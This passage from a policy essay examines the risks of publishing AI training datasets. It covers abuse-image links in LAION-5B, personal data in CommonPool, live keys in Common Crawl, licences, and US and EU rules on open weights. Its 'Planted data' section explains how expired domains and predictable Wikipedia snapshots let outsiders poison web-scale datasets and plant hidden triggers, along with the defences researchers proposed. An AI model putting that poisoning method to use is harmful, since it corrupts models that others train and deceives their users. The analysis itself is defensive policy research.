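LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, a day before Stanford published the report, and asked everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. LAION (2024) complains that it had learned of the findings only a day earlier, from journalists, and that Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Thiel says that the person who first alerted his team had tried and failed to get anyone to act. He does not say whom that person had approached, so both accounts may be true.

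LAION planned to restore its datasets in the second half of January 2024 but did not do so until 30 August. The work was difficult partly because public datasets usually come with a record of every change. Thiel explained that if LAION had deleted only the illegal links, the record would have listed exactly those links.

LAION solved this by also removing tens of millions of other entries, so that comparing the old and new versions does not single out the illegal ones. It identified the illegal entries using about 16 million fingerprints of known abuse images from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, together with a list from Thiel. It compared these with fingerprints it had already computed for every image in LAION-5B, so it never had to open a link. The new version, Re-LAION-5B, has about 5.5 billion entries. Researchers who want it must state their affiliation and agree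 to use it for research.

LAION found 2,236 matching links, about one per 2.6 million entries. These include the 1,008 that Stanford had reported as confirmed. LAION's separate counts for its three sources add up to 2,861, presumably because some links matched more than one list. LAION considers 2,236 an upper bound and says that claims of many thousands are therefore wrong. Many of the links were probably dead by then, so the number that still led to illegal images was likely lower.

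However, this is an upper bound only for images that child-protection organisations already knew about. LAION compared exact fingerprints, which don't match altered images, and unreported abuse images are not on any list. The evidence supports a figure of at least 1,008 links to abuse images in late 2023, and nobody knows how many more the dataset contained when LAION first published it.

Thiel thought that the models trained on LAION-5B did most of the harm. His report says that the illegal images probably influenced those models, but not necessarily drastically, since a model can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex. Withdrawing the dataset left the weights available. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, but by Thiel's estimate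 people had already made thousands of models from it. The dataset itself also did harm, because it pointed to existing images of real victims and put copies on the computers of developers who had not asked for them.

### Identity documents and faces in CommonPool

Personal information is much more common in such datasets than abuse images. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) audited CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion links and captions that researchers released in April 2023 as a successor to LAION-5B. Like LAION-5B, CommonPool comes from Common Crawl, and the two overlap substantially. People had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions 2.2 million times by the time of the audit.

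In April 2025 Hong and colleagues downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries, a thousandth of the total. They used software to flag possible personal information, which produced many false alarms, and then inspected the flagged images themselves. They found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and children's birth certificates.

To estimate the number of résumés, for example, they searched for words such as "curriculum vitae" and found 3,634 images they could download, of which 805 showed legible résumés that did not look fake. They then looked for each person online and counted a résumé only if it shared at least three details, such as a job title and a university, with a public profile or news story. That left 168, from which they estimate that the full dataset has between 136,000 and 200,000. Most of the 168 listed contact details,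 and some also listed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the person's children.

CommonPool's makers had expected some of this and tried to hide faces. They ran face-detection software on the images and published the position of each face it found, so that the download program could blur it. Hong and colleagues checked 100,000 images with a second program, from Amazon, and found 854 that contained real human faces although the first program had detected none. That is 0.85% of the sample, or roughly 109 million images in the full dataset. Most of these faces were very small, so identifying people from them would be difficult. The blurring is also optional, and a user who turns it off still has the published positions of the detected faces.

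The audit measured what the dataset contains, not whether anyone has misused it. Every image was already on an open website when the dataset's makers collected it, so the dataset did not make secret documents public. Hong and colleagues argue that this is not a complete defence. They call the protection people have when information about them is public but scattered, hard to find or short-lived "practical obscurity". Gathering billions of captions and links into one table removes much of that protection. An identity thief could search the table for passports offline, where no search engine could refuse or record the request.

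### Working passwords in Common Crawl

Text archives also contain API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to online services, because programmers sometimes leave them in the code of public web pages. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how Truffle Security, which makes software for finding such secrets, scanned the 2.67 billion web pages in Common Crawl's December 2024 archive.

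The scan used 20 high-performance servers and tested whether each suspected secret still worked. It found 11,908 working secrets on 2.76 million pages. About 63% of these secrets appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times. Nearly 1,500 were for Mailchimp, a bulk email service, and a criminal could use them for phishing.

Despite the title, Truffle Security did not scan DeepSeek's own corpus, which is not public. Leon argues that DeepSeek, like many other developers, trains on text from Common Crawl. Developers filter that text heavily before training, so a finished corpus may contain far fewer keys than the raw archive. Removing duplicates, as Ai2 does for Dolma 3, would reduce the number of copies of a key, but a thief could still use any copy that remained. To remove keys reliably, a developer has to run a scan like Truffle Security's before releasing the corpus.

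A thief looking for leaked keys would have little reason to search a filtered corpus made from Common Crawl, because Common Crawl itself is free and more complete. Publishing such a corpus therefore adds almost no risk from leaked keys. Common Crawl may add some risk compared with the live web, because a key that its owner has deleted from a website can stay in the archive and still work. SANS Internet Storm Center, which follows security threats, points out that Common Crawl goes back many years, while search engines concentrate on current pages.

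### Recalling what people have copied

People can also extract some training data from weights. Hong and colleagues cite experiments that recovered more than a thousand training images from image models, a tiny number compared with the billions of links in a dataset. So when someone wants the material itself, nearly all of the added risk comes from releasing the corpus, and the size of that risk depends on what other public sources already offer.

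| Content | Was it already public? | Does the corpus make it easier to find? | Can anyone recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse images linked from LAION-5B | Yes, illegally, in part on large social media sites | Yes, by gathering links and captions in one place | Websites can delete the originals, but not downloaded copies |
| Identity documents and résumés in CommonPool | Yes, often as copies on image-hosting sites | Yes, especially when the caption describes the document | Websites can delete the originals, but captions and links remain |
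| Working keys in Common Crawl | Yes, in the code of web pages | Yes, because software can scan the whole archive | No, but the owner can cancel the key |
| Dual-use science in text corpora | Mostly, in journals and on websites | Only slightly, unless someone has sorted it by subject | No |

The entry on science is based on the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, which filtered biology papers out of corpora that were already public. A hazardous paper is no easier to find among hundreds of millions of other documents than it was in a library. Pathogen sequences are an exception, because public databases already label them by organism.

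Keys are the easiest of these to fix after a leak. Truffle Security could not contact about 12,000 website owners, so it went to the companies whose customers had leaked the most keys, and together they cancelled several thousand. The cancelled keys are still in the archive, but they no longer work. A person whose passport or face is in a dataset has no such remedy, because a face or date of birth can't be replaced.

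Publishing links instead of images allows harmful content to be partly withdrawn after release. Stanford reported the illegal links it had found to child-protection organisations, which began getting the images removed from the websites that hosted them. Once a website deletes an image, the link to it in existing copies of the dataset stops working. In the CommonPool sample, 21.4% of the links had also stopped working within about two years, and in roughly a fifth of those cases the website was refusing access. But the captions remain, and some give a person's full name, including one that also names a child's illness.

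No one can recall the copies that people made before the deletion. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says it is hard to clean an open dataset, or stop its spread, when no central authority hosts the data. LAION could only urge laboratories with the old version to switch to the new one. Withdrawing LAION-5B also had no effect on CommonPool, another dataset that contained many of the same links.

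Recalling a dataset is even harder when it contains the images themselves. NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training software to detect nudity, became available in June 2019 on Academic Torrents, a platform for sharing research data. The Canadian centre later found more than 120 images of known or identified victims of child sexual abuse in it, according to *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*. By then, more than 250 academic works had cited or used NudeNet. The centre reviewed 50 of these projects and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the software trained on them. Deleting the illegal images from the original website would not have removed them from those 13 projects' copies.

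### Planted data

A published list of links can also expose people who later train models on it to data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that outsiders could change the contents of ten popular datasets after publication. A small number of planted examples can teach a model to make a particular mistake or respond to a hidden trigger.

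Someone who wants to plant data in a training set normally has to guess which web pages a developer will collect, but a published list shows them. Web addresses expire when their owners stop paying for them, and a new owner can replace the images there. Anyone who downloads the dataset's images afterwards gets the replacements, paired with the original captions. Carlini and colleagues calculated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B, or in the similar COYO-700M. For $1,000 they could have controlled at least 0.02% of any of the ten datasets they studied, and 0.79% of the most exposed one. Earlier studies had found that poisoning 0.01% of the data was often enough for an attack to succeed. Older datasets were more vulnerable because more of their addresses had expired.

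Datasets that include periodic copies of Wikipedia have a related weakness. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the copying follows a published order, so an outsider can predict when it will reach a given article. A false edit made just before that time stays in the copy even after volunteers correct the article.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted the defence they recommended. This defence involves publishing a fingerprint of each image so that downloaders can reject any image that has changed, but it also rejects images that a website has merely resized. For Wikipedia, they suggested copying articles in random order, or waiting long enough for volunteers to correct them.

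LAION computed its fingerprints in early 2023 because of this study, as a defence against planted data. A year later it used them to find the abuse images, which made it possible to clean the dataset.

Distributing the full text of a corpus, as Ai2 does with Dolma 3, prevents this kind of tampering because everyone downloads the same files. But deleting a web page then no longer removes its contents from later downloads. Links with fingerprints are a reasonable compromise for images of people, since websites can still delete a picture but nobody can swap it for another. They suit research less well, because the dataset shrinks as links stop working and different groups train on slightly different images.

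Even a corpus that nobody can alter shows which websites its developer chose to collect, and someone could plant material on those sites in the hope that the next version will include it. This may not help an attacker much, because most developers are known to use Common Crawl and Wikipedia whether or not they publish their data. Planted data is a risk to future models, including those of developers who reuse someone else's corpus, but it can't change weights that are already public or help anyone misuse them.

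### What closed corpora may contain

Most of the evidence about what these datasets contain comes from outsiders who could download them. Thiel told Hendrix that his team could examine Stable Diffusion's training data only because its developers had been open about it. He expected people to read his report as a case against open models, but he disagreed with that reading. He suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, and said that companies with closed models should let the public audit their data too. According to Fortune, Stanford scanned only LAION-5B for the report, so the report does not show how other datasets compare.

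If Stable Diffusion's training data had been collected privately from the same web pages, the model would still have been trained on the abuse images, and the people in them would have had no way to find out. Google had already used LAION-400M to train its first Imagen model, but decided not to release the model, partly because of concerns about the training data. By then, outside researchers had found pornography and racist slurs in LAION-400M.

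Public scrutiny can also discourage openness. Thiel said newer versions of Stable Diffusion had better safeguards, but that their makers disclosed less about their training. Hong and colleagues worry that their audit could make developers more secretive for fear of legal trouble. If it does, audits will mostly find faults in the datasets of developers most willing to be checked.

A developer can audit a dataset without making it public. LAION found its 2,236 links by comparing lists of fingerprints, which a company can do privately, and Thiel believes that LAION could have removed every known abuse image before publication if it had worked with a child-safety organisation from the start. A company can also scan for keys and blur faces privately. These steps would remove much of the most harmful material without making the corpus much less useful to researchers, so a developer that publishes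 a corpus without them takes a risk it could largely avoid.

Private checks find only what the developer decides to look for. The researcher who noticed the captions that led to the Stanford investigation did not work for LAION. Re-LAION-5B's access rules still let outside researchers examine the data if they give an affiliation and a research purpose. The rules also give LAION a record of who has requested the data. That record would have been useful in December 2023, when LAION had to post a notice on its website asking holders of the old version to delete it.

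## How licences and laws treat data, code and weights

Ai2, like LAION, once required people who downloaded its training corpus to identify themselves. It dropped the requirement in April 2024, eight months after introducing it. Ai2's first licence for the corpus was a rare attempt to set terms for training data separately from the model trained on it. Governments have mostly written rules for weights or the chips needed to train them.

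### Dolma's two licences

In August 2023, Ai2 released the first version of Dolma, the forerunner of the corpus used to train Olmo 3. It contained 3 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code, books and encyclopaedia articles. Ai2 published it as a "medium-risk artifact" under ImpACT, a set of licences Ai2 had designed.

Under ImpACT, a group of lawyers, ethicists and scientists graded each dataset or model as low, medium or high risk, and the grade set the terms. GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI takes new approach to managing AI risks* illustrates the reasoning with public data and health data, which are both datasets but could enable very different kinds of harm. The scheme left out code, which Ai2 released under ordinary permissive licences. Ai2 summarises the terms as follows.

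| What a user may do | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the dataset or model privately | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make derivatives for private use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pass on the original | Yes, with conditions | No | No |
| Pass on derivatives | Yes, with conditions | Yes, with conditions | No |

Under Dolma's terms, a model trained on the data counted as a derivative, so the terms also applied to models that other developers trained on it. Users had to give their contact details and intended use, disclose any derivative, and pass on the same restrictions. They also had to avoid certain uses, such as military surveillance and generating disinformation.

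Ai2's *ImpACT License High Risk* (2024) covers few of the kinds of misuse that people worry about with open models. It bans uses connected with military weapons, nuclear proliferation, unlabelled machine-written text and some kinds of policing, but doesn't mention hacking, fraud or sexual images. Biological and chemical weapons come up only in a clause about export law, though the ban on military weapons might cover them too.

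If a user broke these rules and did not fix the breach within 30 days, Ai2 could end the licence and say so publicly. This might worry a university or a company, but not someone who had given a false name. Licences on weights have the same weakness. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, cites reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes although the licence forbade it. A corpus licence is probably even harder to enforce, because an outsider can rarely prove which text a model was trained on.

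Most of the criticism was that the licence was too strict. According to The Decoder's *AI2 releases Dolma, the largest open-source dataset for LLMs*, critics said it had so many clauses that Dolma was open but not open source. In April 2024 Ai2 replaced the licence with ODC-BY, a standard licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the data if they credit the source. People who had already downloaded Dolma could switch to the new terms.

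Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains that researchers had used Dolma in ways Ai2 had not expected, such as training multilingual models and predicting what data closed models had learned from, and needed a more flexible licence. The announcement doesn't mention any misuse or say that Ai2 had come to see the corpus as less risky. The licence change also helped Ai2's models qualify as open source. A contributor to a forum of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, cited the change when arguing that OLMo probably met the initiative's definition for AI (*Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*).

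When Ai2 released the first OLMo model in February 2024, it put the weights and code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. For about ten weeks, the training corpus, Dolma, had stricter terms than the model. This makes sense if the main concern is the people whose details are in the data, since a corpus exposes far more of those details than weights do. Ai2 had listed risk to individuals among its design criteria for Dolma. It had masked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and offered a form for requesting the removal of personal data.

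Dolma's new licence probably made little difference to misuse. The text came from Common Crawl and other public collections, and anyone intent on misuse could have ignored the old terms. But Ai2 gave up its record of who held the data.

### US policy on open weights

In Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, President Biden asked for a report on models whose weights are widely available, but did not ask about training data or code. During the consultation, SIIA (2024), a trade association for the software and information industries, told the NTIA it should consider the openness of each core part of an AI system, including training data and code.

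NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but it did not rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks grew. It acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to do this for many of the risks.

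The restrictions the report considered all concerned weights or access to models. They included bans on distributing weights widely, export controls, staged release and government review of model licences. NTIA (2024), a fact sheet on the report, adds that the government could respond to biological risks by restricting access to "material components". That would affect the laboratory stage, which a published pipeline does not make easier.

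The NTIA discussed training data mainly as something that makes open weights more useful. Its *Competition, Innovation, and Research* says the benefits of open weights may depend on whether data, computing power, skilled staff and funding are also available. The NTIA thought open weights were unlikely to have much effect on competition among the most advanced developers, because newcomers would still lack computing power and other resources. The same shortages may also limit what misusers can do with a published training recipe, though the NTIA did not draw this conclusion.

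The order's definition also excluded many smaller models. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* acknowledges as a limitation that its scope excluded many capable models because they have fewer than 10 billion parameters. These include models that people use to make sexual images of children, and every protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained. The report therefore did not assess the models that individuals can most easily afford to retrain.

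Restrictions on publication could also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Some commenters in the NTIA's consultation argued that the amendment covers model weights, as some courts have held that it covers open-source software. The argument seems stronger for a recipe, which is often a scientific paper written for people to read, than for weights, which are a file of numbers.

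President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan encouraged the release of open models and left the decision to developers. Neither the order nor the plan treated publishing a training corpus or recipe as a separate misuse risk.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives some open models lighter duties. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model normally has to do four things:

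1. keep technical documentation that regulators can ask to see
2. give information to companies that build products on the model
3. adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
4. publish a summary of the content used for training.

The Act waives the first two duties for models released under a free and open-source licence. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but doesn't have to publish the corpus, the training code or the recipe. The licence must also let people use, modify and distribute the model. A model under ImpACT's medium- or high-risk terms would not qualify, because users could not distribute it.

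The training summary is still compulsory because, according to the Act's preamble, an open release may reveal little about the data. The preamble describes a summary that lists the main datasets and gives a general account of the other sources. It is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, while still letting developers protect trade secrets. Such a summary is of little use to a misuser, since it can name Common Crawl without revealing how the developer filtered it. For the same reason, Thiel's team could not have found the illegal links in LAION-5B from a summary alone.

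The waiver doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, whether or not the weights are public. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps developers comply, recognises that they can't easily monitor open weights after release. According to Özcan and colleagues, it therefore emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

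These duties could indirectly affect what a developer publishes with its weights. A developer that relied on a pretraining filter to reduce a systemic risk would have to consider whether publishing the rejected documents undermined that safeguard. But the Act has no specific rule on this.

The Act gives open-weight and fully open models the same waiver, and both lose it at the same amount of training compute, so it neither rewards nor penalises a developer for publishing its whole pipeline. Full openness may still expose the developer to more legal risk, because anyone can search a public corpus for copyrighted or personal material, while a competitor that publishes only a summary reveals much less. This risk discourages openness but has little to do with misuse.

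### Export controls and published technology

US export controls on AI have mostly applied to advanced chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended them to weights with its AI diffusion rule, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, presumably because controlling them would achieve little when stronger weights were already public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

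The Commerce Department later used export law in a different way, to restrict access to two closed models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a directive that the department sent to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. It required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could access Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

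The government could enforce that directive because Anthropic ran the models on systems it controlled. Khawam points out that developers lose this control once they publish weights. The same happens when they publish a corpus or recipe. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are easier to control because each one is a physical object that somebody has to make and ship.

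The US Export Administration Regulations also treat published information differently from unpublished information. Unclassified technology and software generally stop being subject to control once someone makes them available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting a file on an open website can be enough. The rules would therefore not normally cover a training recipe in a public paper, or code that anyone can download. This exemption does not apply to an unpublished recipe, so a company might need a licence to send one to a foreign partner if the government controlled that kind of technology.

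This gives developers an odd incentive to release material to everyone, since doing so takes it out of the rules. A dataset with restricted access might be in a weaker legal position than a fully public one, because its terms limit further distribution. This is unlikely to matter for ordinary web text, which the government has no reason to control, but it could matter for sensitive biological measurements, for which Bloomfield and colleagues propose access controls.

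The government can make exceptions. For example, the regulations still cover files posted online that someone can feed straight into a 3D printer or other machine to produce a firearm. This exception covers ready-to-use files, not general knowledge of how guns work. A similar rule for AI would fit weights, or a sorted collection of hazardous documents, better than a training recipe, which is no use without a large amount of computing.

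American controls would not cover work done in other countries. Developers in Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have published full pipelines, and someone planning misuse can download those from anywhere.

### Tiered release and the companies' letter

*Beyond the Binary*, dated July 2025 and circulated as a preprint in February 2026, proposes that a model's openness depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models would remain freely available. If a frontier model exceeded a risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could use it, either by downloading the weights or by working in a controlled environment without receiving them. The developer would not release a model that no arrangement made safe.

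These tiers apply to weights, which Özcan and colleagues regard as the key to repurposing a model. But they write that releasing weights, data and code together "expands the attack surface", because training data can make it easier to retrain or repurpose a model. They don't estimate how much easier, and retraining is seldom the cheapest way to misuse a model.

Özcan and colleagues use EleutherAI as an example of a group that publishes everything, and say that such groups typically have no formal process for deciding what to release. That is less true of EleutherAI's later work, since the *Deep Ignorance* team considered the risks and withheld the documents its filter had removed. Özcan and colleagues' most useful recommendation on pipelines is that funders should pay for research into which components contribute most to real-world risk, which nobody has yet measured directly.

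In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. CBS News reports that the signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models increase transparency, help people find and fix vulnerabilities, and give defenders tools as capable as attackers' tools. Anthropic did not sign, and days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as to make them easier.

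In the passages CBS News quotes, neither side separates the weights from the rest of the pipeline. Defenders who want a capable model to investigate an attack need the weights. The transparency argument applies more strongly to the training corpus than to the weights. A company can therefore support the letter while keeping its corpus secret, even though that is what auditors would most want to see.

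### Thresholds based on compute

EU and US rules on which models need attention have mainly been based on the amount of computing used in training. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Both thresholds lapsed when Trump rescinded the order. The European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ operations as a rough test of whether a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose.

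Three of the models discussed earlier fall below these thresholds when their training compute is estimated at six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Training operations | Threshold for comparison | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, pretraining | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | EU systemic risk, 10²⁵ | 11% |
| *Deep Ignorance* model | 2.3 × 10²² | EU general-purpose model, 10²³ | 23% |
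| Largest protein model from Maiwald and colleagues | 5.7 × 10²¹ | Former US threshold for biological sequences, 10²³ | 6% |

For general-purpose language models, training compute is a reasonable first guide to which weights could be dangerous, because models trained with more of it are usually more capable. It is not much help in estimating what a misuser has to spend. The chip controls depend more directly on the assumption that compute is the main constraint. They can slow a government that wants to train a frontier model, but a group that fine-tunes downloaded weights may need only one rented processor.

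These compute thresholds give little guidance where data is the scarce resource. Experts can assemble a collection of hazardous papers with almost no computing power, and measuring a virus in a laboratory takes none. Laws on privacy and abuse images apply to datasets because of what the files contain, whether or not anyone trains a model on them. The proposed access rules for pathogen data would instead grade data by what a model could learn from it. Until similar rules become law, a developer could publish a small biological model together with its own sensitive measurements and stay far below every compute threshold in the table.
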